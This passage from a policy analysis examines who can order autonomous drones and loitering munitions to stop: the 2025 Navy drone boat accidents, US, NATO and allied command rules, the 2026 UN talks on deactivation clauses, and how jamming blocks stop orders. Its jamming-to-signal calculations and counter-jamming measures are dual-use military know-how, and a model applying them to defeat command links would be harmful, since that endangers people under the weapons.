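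The programme office, which manages the purchase and upkeep of a type of munition, is usually best placed to keep that record. It deals with the manufacturer, and can hold up deliveries and arrange a correction. But it does not command the units that already have the munition. If a combatant commander has 400 of them in a forward depot, stopping deliveries will not prevent their launch. The programme office can warn the units, and it may be able to persuade the service's leaders to issue an order.

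### The drone boat accidents of 2025

Two accidents off California in 2025 are the best public example of how the US military reacts when autonomous equipment goes wrong. Both happened in tests without live weapons and involved the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a 16-foot (5-metre) boat from BlackSea Technologies, although the Navy declined to confirm the type of boat in the earlier accident.

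On 23 June, support boats were towing several GARCs out of Channel Islands Harbor to test autonomy software from L3Harris and Anduril. The software was supposed to stay off until the boats were well out to sea, but one GARC suddenly switched into autonomous mode while still on a tow rope. Its instructions were to keep 80 metres away from everything else. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* gives a detailed account, which Isegoria's blog post *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026) quotes at length.

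The GARC sped off, slowed, sped up again and swerved from side to side until the towboat capsized and its captain fell into the water. It then turned back and headed for the towboat at speed. The captain of another towboat steered between the GARC and the man in the water, and a third boat picked him up. The accident took three minutes, and he was not seriously injured.

Investigators found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the safety lock on autonomous mode. L3Harris, whose software the boat was running, said the operator was not its employee. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from a mixture of human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the added autonomy software. The two explanations are compatible. The mistaken message explains why the GARC started moving,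 but not why it turned back towards the towboat. Manson reports that the reason for the turn is still unclear.

The captain towing the GARC noticed the problem at once, but he had no way to take control of the boat, although an operator on the dock could change its mode remotely. So a clearer rule about who may give a stop order would not have helped him. The boats later received a physical button to block accidental commands of this kind, and they now display their mode prominently. These changes should make a repeat less likely, but it is not clear that they would let a towboat captain stop a GARC that was already moving.

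The Navy ended the test early. A spokesperson said that "the training activity immediately held a safety stand-down", a pause to review safety, with everyone involved (DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*), so the people running the exercise stopped it themselves. The spokesperson did not say how long the stand-down lasted, but the Navy was testing drone boats off California again before the end of July.

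In that July test, one drone boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software problem, another hit its side at speed, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. One boat came from BlackSea and the other from its rival Saronic. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) described the collision as apparently the first high-profile accident of its kind.

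The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that had acquired the technology for the tests, then paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. Reuters reported that the pause was indefinite. The Navy's procurement office for drone boats was also under review after a series of setbacks, and people familiar with the matter said the Navy might restructure or close it.

None of these steps withdrew the GARC from service. The stand-down covered the people in one exercise, and the pause covered one company's contract. The pause was fairly precise, because a GARC can run another company's software, but it would not by itself have required units to stop using boats that ran L3Harris software.

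Several organisations shared responsibility for the boats. The commander of the Navy's Pacific surface forces set up a squadron in May 2024 to oversee GARCs (U.S. Navy (2024)). The Defense Innovation Unit bought technology for the tests, a Navy office handled procurement, and outside companies supplied the software. Each could halt its own part of the work. The U.S. Navy says another small drone boat project, sUSV Next, is due to move from the Defense Innovation Unit to a Navy programme office and a different squadron, which will change who can stop it.

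In mid-2025, Manson writes, the leaders of the Replicator drone programme were not yet comfortable with putting live ammunition on an unmanned boat. A year later, the Navy confirmed the GARC's first live-fire training exercise (Barrett (2026), *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*). GARCs running Anduril's software struck a retired warship, the USS Peleliu, as one-way attack drones (Sandboxx (2026)). The same accidental switch into autonomous mode could be far worse on an armed boat.

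### What the new command and portfolio manager would change

The Pentagon is trying to bring its drone programmes together. In mid-2026 Hegseth created the post of direct reporting portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems (Williams (2026), in *Under new management*). A portfolio manager oversees a group of related purchasing programmes, and "direct reporting" suggests that this one answers to the department's leaders rather than to one of the services.

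Such a manager could be very useful when two services have bought the same faulty drone, because one person could halt deliveries to both and press the manufacturer to fix the fault. But the manager appears to have no published authority to order units to stop using drones they already have. The post would improve coordination on the ownership side but leave it separate from the operational side.

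The services have their own purchasing managers, who can be replaced quickly. In August 2026 the Navy removed Rebecca Gassler, its acquisition executive for robotic and autonomous systems, eight months after appointing her (Barrett (2026), in *Navy removes the head of its drone program*). A unit that discovers a fault needs a contact that stays the same when managers change, such as a permanently staffed office.

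The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would be the military's 12th combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026). *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service would also set up a component command. These components could give the new headquarters a direct route to each service's drone units, though much depends on what authority they receive.

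Officials want the Autonomous Warfare Command to have "service-like authorities". US Special Operations Command is a precedent, as a combatant command that also trains its forces and buys specialised equipment for them. With similar powers over drones, the Autonomous Warfare Command could both own them and command their use, and might be able to withdraw a faulty type without first persuading a separate service.

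That is still a plan. Under the 30 November memo that Vincent obtained, officials were to discuss the proposed authorities with Congress by 31 December and nominate a commander by 7 January. Vincent mentions no power to withdraw drones in describing the one-page memo. A command whose success depends on fielding many drones would have an incentive to keep using one whose safety is in doubt, which is a good reason to let a separate safety authority ground drones too.

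The Senate committee's draft suggests a more limited role for the command in operations. As Liang describes it, the command would prepare forces, oversee joint training and doctrine, and make systems work together, but would employ them in operations through other commands. Theatre commanders might then keep day-to-day control of their drones. Even so, the command could use its doctrine to define stop orders for drones as precisely as air defence doctrine defines hold fire.

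The Secretary of Defense can already issue a worldwide stop order for a faulty drone, so this probably does not require legislation, as a new combatant command would. He could presumably delegate that power now to a named official, on the condition that he confirm each order within, say, 72 hours. This would be a much smaller reform than creating a combatant command, and could take effect long before October 2027.

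### One fault in two theatres

The Navy already operates drone boats in both the Middle East and the Pacific, though not necessarily the same type. Sandboxx mentions the GARCs in the Pacific exercise and a strike by Saronic's Corsair boats on an Iranian submarine repair facility. The munition with the harvester fault from the earlier example could also be in use in both regions. A unit in the Middle East might then see one dive towards a farmer's harvester.

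| What has to stop | Who can order it | What doctrine leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| One attack | The operator or the unit commander | Whether an abort call from another unit binds the operator |
| One mission | The unit commander or a superior in the operation | Whether a call to "abort" means the dive or the whole flight |
| All use in one theatre | The combatant commander | Whether units may still use the munition in self-defence, and what applies to units out of contact |
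| All use worldwide | The Secretary of Defense | Whether the owning service can bind a combatant commander who wants to keep using it |

The operator can abort the dive without asking anyone. The unit commander can then end the mission, recalling the munition if it can land. The cause hardly matters at this stage, because a mistaken stop means losing at most one munition and one target.

If a unit sees the same error twice, the combatant commander for the Middle East can halt every launch in the theatre, and subordinate commanders can halt launches by their own units while they wait for a decision. The order has to name the software version as well as the munition model, because one faulty program could be in several types of drone. L3Harris, for example, says its software can control craft and equipment from different manufacturers.

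That order does not bind the combatant commander for the Pacific, who might have good reasons to disagree with it. If his forces use the munition only against landing craft at sea, there are no harvesters to hit, and a worldwide withdrawal would take away a useful weapon for little gain in safety. But nobody yet knows what else the software confuses with armoured vehicles, so he might be wrong to assume that fishing boats are safe.

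The service that owns the munition could advise against using it, stop supplying it and perhaps suspend its certification. If the Pacific commander still wanted to launch, doctrine does not clearly establish who would prevail below the Secretary of Defense. If the Army and the Marine Corps both owned the munition, they might reach different conclusions from the same evidence. The new portfolio manager could coordinate the correction, but apparently could not ground the munition in either theatre.

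A rule for faulty drones could usefully follow air defence doctrine, which lets subordinate commanders raise the warning level for an air attack in their own region but not lower it below the area commander's level. It would let the owning service halt a type everywhere for a short time, and let any combatant commander extend the halt in his own theatre. Only the Secretary, or an official he had named in advance, could lift the worldwide halt early or exempt a theatre. The Pacific commander could still make his case about landing craft, but his units would not launch the munition in the meantime.

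## NATO, allied and international rules on deactivation

The US Secretary of Defense can settle a dispute between a military service that wants to ground a drone and a commander who wants to keep flying it. No one in NATO has that power. Its members decide by consensus, and each government keeps the final say over its own forces even after lending them to a NATO commander.

### NATO's governability principle

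In October 2021 NATO defence ministers endorsed its first strategy on artificial intelligence, which contains six principles of responsible use. Under one of them, governability, members commit to developing and using AI applications according to their intended functions. People must be able to interact with them appropriately, detect and avoid unintended consequences, and take steps "such as disengagement or deactivation of systems, when such systems demonstrate unintended behaviour".

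The wording closely resembles the US "Governable" principle and has the same two gaps, since it covers only AI and only unintended behaviour. It is slightly looser than the US version because it mentions deactivation only as an example of a step that members should be able to take. A drone that its operator could send home but not switch off would probably comply.

When NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024, it kept the principles and focused on adopting AI faster and testing it better. The Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, made up of national experts, has worked on turning the principles into a certification standard. Certification could help show that a stop function works before a system is fielded, but the board does not command any forces.

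The principle is a political commitment, so a member that ignored it would break no treaty, and no NATO inspector could ground its drones. It takes effect only when members write it into their own procurement rules, doctrine and training, and each member decides who may order a deactivation.

### What a country lends to a coalition commander

Under NATO doctrine, only national armed forces hold "full command", the authority over every aspect of a unit's operations and administration. A country that contributes a unit to an operation transfers fewer powers, usually operational or tactical control. NATO operational control resembles the American version, except that the commander may not split the unit and employ its parts separately. A NATO commander could therefore order a battalion's drone team to stop flying, but could not reassign the team to another battalion without the contributing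 country's consent.

Countries also attach caveats, which restrict where or how the commander may use their forces. A government might, for instance, forbid its loitering munitions from selecting their own targets within 5 km of a town. Caveats work well for risks that a government can foresee, but they are little help when a munition in a permitted area turns out to have a fault.

During an operation, many coalitions have national representatives at headquarters who can veto a use of their own country's forces. Officers call them "red card holders". In air operations, the representative typically reviews planned targets and can refuse one that would breach national law or policy. That country's aircraft then stay out of the strike, though another country's may carry it out.

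A red card is less useful against a weapon already in flight, because its holder has to learn of the problem and then reach the operator. A warning can take a long time to reach the right person. In September 2016, American, British, Danish and Australian aircraft took part in a coalition attack on Syrian government troops near Deir ez-Zor, whom the coalition had mistaken for Islamic State fighters. A Russian officer rang the coalition's hotline to report the mistake, but chose to wait for his usual contact instead of telling the officer who answered. US Central Command's investigation put the delay at 27 minutes, during which the coalition carried out 15 of its 37 strikes. The hypothetical munition from the earlier example would fly 54 km in that time. The coalition halted the attack once the message got through, so the problem was missing information rather than a lack of authority.

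### A Dutch munition under a Polish commander

Suppose a Dutch unit in a Polish-led NATO brigade launches the hypothetical munition. The Polish brigade commander has operational control of the unit. Eight minutes into the flight, a Polish patrol reports civilians in the search area.

The Polish commander may order the munition back, because the power to direct a mission includes the power to end it. The Dutch operator can abort an attack without waiting for him, and the Dutch unit commander can end the mission. If the Dutch red card holder or the government in The Hague hears the news first, either can have the unit stop, even if the Polish commander wants to continue. Neither country can force the other to continue. This is good for safety because one objection is enough to stop the mission, but the Dutch government may withdraw the munition while the Polish commander is relying on it to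 cover a retreat.

The Dutch crew would normally hold the codes that the munition accepts. Operational control gives the Polish commander the right to give the crew orders, but it does not give his headquarters the means to send commands to the munition. If shellfire destroyed the Dutch control station, he would still have the authority to order a recall, but nobody could carry it out.

The Dutch could guard against this by giving a Polish control station a copy of the codes. But the Polish crew could then also redirect the munition, perhaps in breach of a Dutch caveat, and the enemy would have a second place to steal the codes from. A separate code that worked only for abort and recall would solve the first problem and reduce the second, because a thief could use it to stop munitions but not to redirect them. Allies would do best to settle this before the operation, when they agree on the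 transfer of authority.

The two countries might agree to stop the munition but disagree about how. The Dutch might want to destroy it at once to keep the enemy from getting its software, while the Polish commander might want it to fly another 4 km to get clear of his troops. The munition would be flying at 2 km a minute, so they would have two minutes to decide.

A fault shared by every munition of a type is harder to deal with. If the Netherlands grounds the munition because it mistakes harvesters for armoured vehicles, Polish units that own the same model may go on using it. The NATO commander of the operation could halt its use by every unit under his control, but only the Polish authorities could stop Polish units under national command from launching it a few kilometres away.

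### NATO's technical standards for drones

Allies can share control of a drone if they design it for sharing. STANAG 4586, NATO's standard for drone control systems, defines common messages so that one country's control station can work with another's aircraft. Of its five levels of interoperability, level 1 only lets a station receive the drone's data indirectly, level 4 lets it control the drone in flight, and level 5 adds launch and landing. If a Polish station were the backup for a Dutch munition, it would need level 4 to recall the munition, which would also let it fly the munition elsewhere. The standard thus makes it easier to share full flight control than to share only the power to stop the munition.

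STANAG 4586 also has a message for flight termination, with separate steps for arming the termination system and triggering it, so a single mistaken message should not bring down a drone. The standard covers the form of the command, but a country still has to decide whether to fit a termination system and who may use it.

STANAG 4671 sets airworthiness requirements for fixed-wing military drones that weigh between 150 kg and 20,000 kg at take-off. The drone's flight manual must contain a strategy for handling loss of the command link, and the crew must get an alert when the link fails. The drone also needs an emergency recovery capability. This can be a flight termination system that ends normal flight immediately, a procedure that the crew or the drone carries out to reduce the danger to people on the ground, or both.

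These requirements are much more concrete than the governability principle, but they are meant to keep aircraft from falling on people. STANAG 4671 does not cover weapons release, deliberate interference with the command link, or flight that the crew cannot predict, which are among the main concerns with an autonomous weapon in combat. A munition like the Switchblade 600, at about 15 kg, is also far below the standard's weight threshold. NATO has a separate standard for lighter fixed-wing drones, STANAG 4703, but airworthiness rules are poorly suited to an aircraft that is designed to crash.

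NATO members may decline to ratify a NATO standard or ratify it with reservations. A coalition commander therefore cannot assume that two allies' drones will respond the same way when they lose their control link.

### British, French, Dutch and Australian rules

Britain's main rulebook for military AI, JSP 936, dates from November 2024. It requires each defence organisation to have a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees how the ministry's ethical principles for AI are applied there. Directive 3000.09 has no closely equivalent role within each armed service. But the officer's role is governance, and a unit with a munition in the air would still take orders from its own commander.

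*The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), a British doctrine note, placed legal responsibility on the last person to order a particular drone activity. That person also had to ensure that the drone was used lawfully throughout the task. On that view, responsibility continues after launch. The note acknowledged that this principle assumed predictable behaviour after the order, and that this would become a problem as systems grew more complex and operated for longer.

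Joint Doctrine Publication 0-30.2, the British drone doctrine that replaced the note in 2017, classed a system as autonomous only if it could understand higher-level intent and direction. A munition that searches for vehicles within a set area would probably not qualify. Britain's assurances that it has no fully autonomous weapons are therefore weak evidence about whether its operators can call off the weapons it does have.

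Under British aviation safety rules, most military aircraft also have a duty holder, a senior officer who is personally accountable for the risk to life and must restrict or halt flying if that risk becomes intolerable. A duty holder could clearly ground a drone whose engine kept failing over villages. Grounding one because it attacked harvesters would be a less usual use of the power, but the risk to life would be at least as great.

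France divides weapons differently. In 2021 its Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces minister, recommended that France renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons, meaning those that could change their own operating rules or rules of engagement without any human assessment. It considered partially autonomous lethal weapons acceptable under certain conditions, including that military command remains responsible for their use. Because the distinction depends on whether a weapon can change its orders, a munition that followed its original orders but could not receive new ones might count as only partially autonomous.

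The Netherlands once included the inability to stop a weapon in its definition of an autonomous weapon. In 2015, two Dutch advisory bodies, one on international affairs and one on international law, proposed defining an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets matching set criteria after a human decides to deploy it, and that nobody can stop once the attack is launched. A munition with a working abort button would fall outside this definition. The advisory bodies held that humans exercise control mainly through the earlier decisions about targets, place and weapon. The commander who decides to deploy the weapon therefore bears the main responsibility, but may be able to do little if something changes later.

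In 2019, Australia described its approach to the UN expert group as a "system of control" that runs from design and legal review through training and rules of engagement to evaluation after an operation. Commanders and operators remain accountable at their respective stages. This division of work is sensible, but it can leave no office responsible for a fault that affects every system of one type. Of the four countries' texts, only Britain's safety rules point to a particular person who should halt the use of a whole type.

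### The 2023 Political Declaration

The United States launched its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 and released a revised text that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it, including most NATO members but neither Russia nor China. Under the declaration, endorsing states should have safeguards against failures. Like NATO's principle, it gives deactivation as an example, citing the ability to respond "by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems" that show unintended behaviour.

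The declaration also provides for senior officials to oversee the development and deployment of military AI, including weapons, that could have serious consequences. Each state chooses those officials. Like NATO's principle, the declaration is not legally binding, but it extends to many states outside the alliance and gives coalition partners there a common starting point.

### The UN draft on deactivation

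Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, attackers must call off or pause an attack once it is clear that they are aiming at something non-military or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. This duty falls on people and does not expressly require states to build weapons that can receive an abort order. If a munition has no receiver, a commander who learns after launch that civilians are at risk cannot cancel the attack, and the legal question becomes whether the launch was acceptable.

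The UN talks in Geneva produced a draft that would help to close this gap. The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. In 2023 these states asked a group of governmental experts to formulate "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The Netherlands chaired the group.

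The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of 18 December 2025, includes a clause under which states should ensure that someone can deactivate these weapons "in a timely manner" and/or that the weapons can destroy, switch off or neutralise themselves. Unlike the NATO principle, the clause covers weapons without AI and does not depend on unintended behaviour.

The words "and/or" greatly loosen the requirement for weapons that operate without a radio link. A munition that destroyed itself after 40 minutes would comply even if nobody could stop it before then. This is reasonable for a drone in heavy jamming, where a deactivation order might never arrive, but it means the clause would not guarantee the commander in the example any way to protect the civilians. The clause also doesn't define "timely", and eight minutes could be quick for a ship but far too slow for a loitering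 munition.

The draft combined the clause with limits on a weapon's targets, duration, area and number of engagements, and with operation under "a responsible chain of command and control". It did not specify who in that chain would order a deactivation. Its accountability provisions were firmer in one respect, because states "must" have effective ways to investigate and report incidents that may violate the law of war. The US Senate committee's proposed incident repository would go further by including near misses, such as a munition that dived at a harvester and missed.

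All this was provisional, because the group treated nothing as agreed until everything was. A new draft followed on 7 July 2026, according to the document list of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. When the final session began, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the delegates, urged states to keep paragraph 36 of the draft, which included the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) also wanted states to retain the existing elements, and proposed adding a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly and a rule restricting the others to objects that are military by nature. That restriction should also give a weapon's owner fewer reasons to call it off.

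### What happened to the draft in September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September, though its official date is 4 September. The report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, but Russia, the United States and some other states had insisted on changes. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists the removal of references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The changes also narrowed the text from international law as a whole to the law of war.

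The list of cuts does not mention deactivation, though it may not be exhaustive. Even if the deactivation clause survives, the other cuts would weaken it. Designers have to build in a stop function before a weapon leaves the factory, because a commander cannot add a radio receiver to a munition in flight. A duty that applies only to use would therefore often come too late. Removing the reference to reliability would also weaken the clause, because a stop function that works three times in five may satisfy a rule that requires only that the weapon have one.

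The Washington Post reported further details of the last day, which other outlets summarised. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026) reports that the deletions included a requirement for people to review targets that AI had selected. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a Chinese account for the news agency Xinhua, adds that the United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers into a closed meeting, and that smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. Several of the deleted provisions resembled ones in the Pentagon's 2023 directive. The United States apparently either objected to an international version of rules it already applied at home or was preparing to change those rules.

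The report's definition of an autonomous weapon also complicates stop orders. Legal scholar Aurel Sari notes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the definition now describes the system as a "combination" of weapons and components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required the parts to be functionally integrated. In a network, one sensor may find a target, a program elsewhere may confirm it and any of several weapons may strike it, and these roles can change with circumstances. Sari concludes that it may not be possible to determine in advance which combination makes up the weapon system.

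It may then be unclear what an order to deactivate the system applies to. Suppose a program at headquarters mistakes harvesters for targets and sends their positions to six munitions. Switching off one munition leaves five that can still attack. Switching off the program prevents new errors, but munitions that have already received a position may continue. The broad definition at least gives states a reason to plan for deactivating both the program and the munitions, much as CSIS recommended for the US directive.

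The chair also explained the boundary between autonomous and other weapons. In the United Nations transcript of the 4 September session, he said a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If the system instead picks the objects from within a class of targets, the weapon remains within the definition. The Pentagon draws essentially the same line, between a formation of tanks and a model of tank.

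Türkiye joined the consensus but attached conditions that would limit the effect of the rules about human control. Its delegate said that references to human judgment and control created no new legal standards and did not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. In Türkiye's view, even provisions with the word "must" reflected each state's existing obligations, and Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I. It also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty. Under this interpretation, which other states may not share, a state might concede little by accepting the text.

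### The November review conference

Most parties to the convention wanted to go further. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported negotiating binding rules, 70 of them parties to the convention. Russia and the United States resisted, and because the convention works by consensus, either could block the majority.

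The states met again in Geneva in November 2026 for the convention's Seventh Review Conference. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia held up the agenda on the first day. Early in the week, a clear majority nevertheless supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within one year. By Thursday evening, states had put all the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text.

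On the last night, supporters of a treaty first gave up the firm commitment to a protocol in favour of an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning they were offering to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which left open whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation is said to have had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

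The final mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The eventual instrument could still include a deactivation clause, but the United States and Russia can each veto the clause, weaken it or keep the whole text voluntary.

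States that want a binding duty sooner may have to negotiate elsewhere. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had warned of a possible breakaway treaty as early as March, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters. Without the consensus rule, the states negotiating such a treaty could drop the "and/or" and require each weapon to have both a timer and a way for people to stop it. They could also agree to tell one another when they ground a faulty type of weapon, which would help the Dutch and Polish units in the example. But the treaty would bind only the states that joined, and the United States and Russia would be very unlikely to join, given their conduct in Geneva.

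## Getting a stop order through jamming, and keeping the enemy from sending one

A legal duty to be able to deactivate a weapon achieves little if the order cannot reach the weapon. Most stop orders travel by radio, which an enemy can jam or spoof. Jamming blocks the order with radio noise, so the weapon carries on. Spoofing sends the weapon a false order, so the enemy could use the stop function to disable weapons that are working properly. Defending against both is difficult because every check that keeps out false orders can also make the weapon reject a genuine one.

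### How jamming defeats a command link

A jammer's signal has to reach the receiver, wherever the transmitter is. *EW 102*, a textbook on electronic warfare, gives the example of a drone sending data to the ground. To block that link, the jamming signal must reach the ground station. Stop orders go the other way, so the signal must reach the drone. This is usually easier, because an attacking drone flies towards the enemy's jammers and away from its own control station.

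The result depends on how strong the jamming is compared with the genuine signal when both arrive at the drone. Radio power spreads out as it travels. In free space, with no ground or obstacles nearby, a signal is a quarter as strong at twice the distance. Dividing the strength of the jamming by the strength of the signal gives:

J/S = (Pj·Gj / Ps·Gs)·(Rs/Rj)²

- J and S are the power of the jamming and of the genuine signal at the drone's receiver.
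- Pj and Ps are the transmitting power of the jammer and of the control station.
- Gj and Gs are the gains of their antennas: how much each one concentrates its power towards the drone, compared with an antenna that radiates equally in all directions.
- Rj and Rs are the distances from the jammer and from the control station to the drone.

The formula assumes that all the jamming falls on the frequencies the receiver uses, and that the drone's antenna picks up both signals equally well. A longer version in RF Essentials' *How do I calculate the effective radiated power required*, a vendor's reference page, drops the second assumption by adding the receiving antenna's gain in each direction.

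Suppose the loitering munition is 20 km from a 10 W control station and 2 km from a 100 W jammer, and the two transmitters have equal antennas. The jammer has ten times the power and is ten times closer, so J/S, the strength of the jamming relative to the order, is (100/10) × (20/2)² = 1,000.

Engineers usually give this ratio in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is another factor of ten, so 1,000 is 30 dB. At 0 dB the two signals are equally strong. Below 0 dB, jamming usually doesn't work, according to *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links* (2022), an article in the electronic warfare journal JED.

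Distance matters more than power here. If the jammer were only as powerful as the control station, J/S would still be 100, or 20 dB. The link also gets worse as the munition approaches the jammer. If the munition flies straight from the control station to the jammer, J/S is 10 dB at the halfway point, 11 km from each, 30 dB with 2 km to go, and about 51 dB with 200 m to go. A stop order is therefore most likely to get through early in the flight, when the unit is least likely to know of a reason to send one.

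The figures can be worse close to the ground. Reflections off the ground partly cancel a signal, so over long distances its strength falls with roughly the fourth power of distance. JED uses a formula of this kind for simple antennas over flat ground. With all the antennas at the same low height, the example would give 50 dB instead of 30 dB. The 30 dB figure suits a munition high enough to have a clear view of both transmitters.

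The link back to the unit is harder to jam from the same place, because the unit is 22 km from the jammer. Even if the munition's transmitter has only 1 W, the jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S) at the control station is about 83, or 19 dB, and a good antenna or a hill blocking the jammer could offset most of that. The crew might therefore see refugees on the munition's video and have no way to call it off.

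### Winning the link back

For reliable reception, a signal typically has to be about ten times as strong as the interference, which is a J/S of −10 dB. The unit in the example has a J/S of 30 dB, so it has to make up 40 dB. Doing that with power alone would take a 100 kW transmitter, which is impractical for a small field unit and would reveal its exact position to the enemy.

Most improvement comes from better antennas, according to JED. Giving the control station an antenna with 100 times the gain would win back 20 dB without more power. But its beam would be only about 20 degrees wide, so the crew would have to keep it pointed at the munition, and they may not know where the munition is if the return link is down.

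The munition could also carry several small antennas and combine their signals so that anything from the jammer's direction cancels out. RF Essentials puts the benefit at 20–40 dB for radars with large antenna arrays. A 15 kg munition has much less room and would probably do worse. Each extra jammer in a new direction also requires another antenna, which adds to the cost of a weapon that its owner expects to lose.

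Spread-spectrum coding can overcome more jamming, but it sends the order more slowly. The control station replaces each bit of the order with a long, random-looking pattern of much shorter pulses, which spreads the signal across a wide band of frequencies. The munition's receiver has the same pattern and adds up the pulses in step with it. The jamming does not follow the pattern, so most of it cancels out.

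The gain is roughly the bandwidth divided by the data rate. An order sent at 1,000 bits a second over a 10 MHz band gains a factor of 10,000, or 40 dB, the amount required in the example. Live video at 2 million bits a second over the same band would gain only 7 dB.

A link that is far too weak for piloting can therefore still carry a stop order, which may be only a few dozen bits long. This is a good reason to give a munition a slow, separate receiver just for stop orders. But wide bands are scarce when hundreds of drones share the air, and an enemy who captures a munition may be able to extract the pattern. Even with 40 dB of gain, the example's link would fail within 2 km of the jammer, or for the last minute of the flight towards it.

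Frequency hopping works on the same principle. The transmitter and receiver jump between channels in a secret order, so the jammer has to follow the signal or cover every channel at once. Across 100 channels, the 100 W jammer could put only 1 W on each, a loss of 20 dB.

A relay drone shortens the distance the signal has to travel, but the jammer can reach the relay's receiver too. If a 10 W relay hovered 2 km behind the munition, J/S would be 10 dB on the second leg but 23 dB on the first, from the control station to the relay, and the order has to get through on both. The best place on the straight line is about 15.4 km from the station, where J/S is 17 dB on both legs. A relay there lowers J/S by 13 dB, but the unit has to fly a second aircraft within range of the enemy.

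Satellites can help a stop order get through jamming because their signals come from above, so the munition can use an antenna that picks up little from the ground. In spring 2026, the military analyst Rob Lee described SpaceX's Starlink network as almost impossible to jam (The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026)). But by July, Ukrainian drone crews were describing Russian jammers near towns and military sites, and said some could disrupt Starlink (Reuters' *Russia deploys powerful jammers to disrupt Starlink in war against Ukraine's drones* (2026)).

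Russia has since fielded more of these jammers and started to camouflage them. Mukhina (2026), in *The days are long gone when EW complex looked like six trailers*, cites an estimate by Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist, that each covers 25 square km. If that area is a circle, it is 5.6 km across, and the hypothetical munition would cross it in less than three minutes. A munition only passing through could receive a stop order on the far side, but one searching for targets inside the circle could not. If the jammer is there to protect a town, there are probably civilians below that munition.

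Ukraine also attacks the jammers, and its General Staff announced a strike on one satellite-jamming station in November (The Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine strikes Russian satellite communications jamming station, General Staff says*, 2026). Destroying a jammer may restore a link permanently, but it is much too slow to help a unit whose munition is already in the air. Whoever runs a satellite network can also restrict the link.

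### Repeating the order

A control station can send a stop order repeatedly. If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting through, the chance that 60 attempts all fail is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. At one attempt a second, the order therefore has about a 95% chance of arriving within a minute and about a 50% chance of arriving within 14 seconds.

This assumes that the attempts are independent, as they roughly are when random bursts of noise cause the failures. Continuous jamming breaks that assumption. Suppose that on one flight in 20 the jammer is off and every attempt succeeds, while on the other 19 it is on throughout and every attempt fails. The chance of getting an order through is then 5%, whether the sender makes one attempt, 60 or 6,000.

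Real jamming usually falls between these extremes. The enemy crew may switch its jammer off to save power or to let its own side's drones pass. The munition also moves, so a hill may come between it and the jammer. The unit should keep sending the order for as long as the munition could be in the air, because the same jamming may block all 60 attempts made in one minute. Sending continuously makes the control station easier to find and attack, so the unit may have to choose between its own safety and that of the people under the munition. If the jamming never lets up, only a mechanism that needs no order, such as a permission timer, will end the flight early.

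### How long the whole stop takes

Suppose civilians enter the munition's search area ten minutes after launch. Noticing and deciding take eight minutes, as in the earlier example. The other times in the table are also assumptions, chosen to be plausible for a trained crew facing intermittent jamming.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| A report about the civilians reaches the unit | 5 minutes |
| The commander decides to stop the munition | 3 minutes |
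| The crew selects the munition and sends the order | 30 seconds |
| The munition receives and authenticates the order | 1 minute |
| The munition breaks off and turns away | 15 seconds |
| The crew receives confirmation | 15 seconds |
| Total | 10 minutes |

The munition flies 19.5 km between the civilians' arrival and the moment it turns away. A link free of jamming would shorten that flight by about a minute, while halving the time the crew takes to notice the civilians and decide what to do would shorten it by four minutes. Money might therefore be better spent on a direct line between the patrols that see civilians and the crews that fly munitions than on a better radio.

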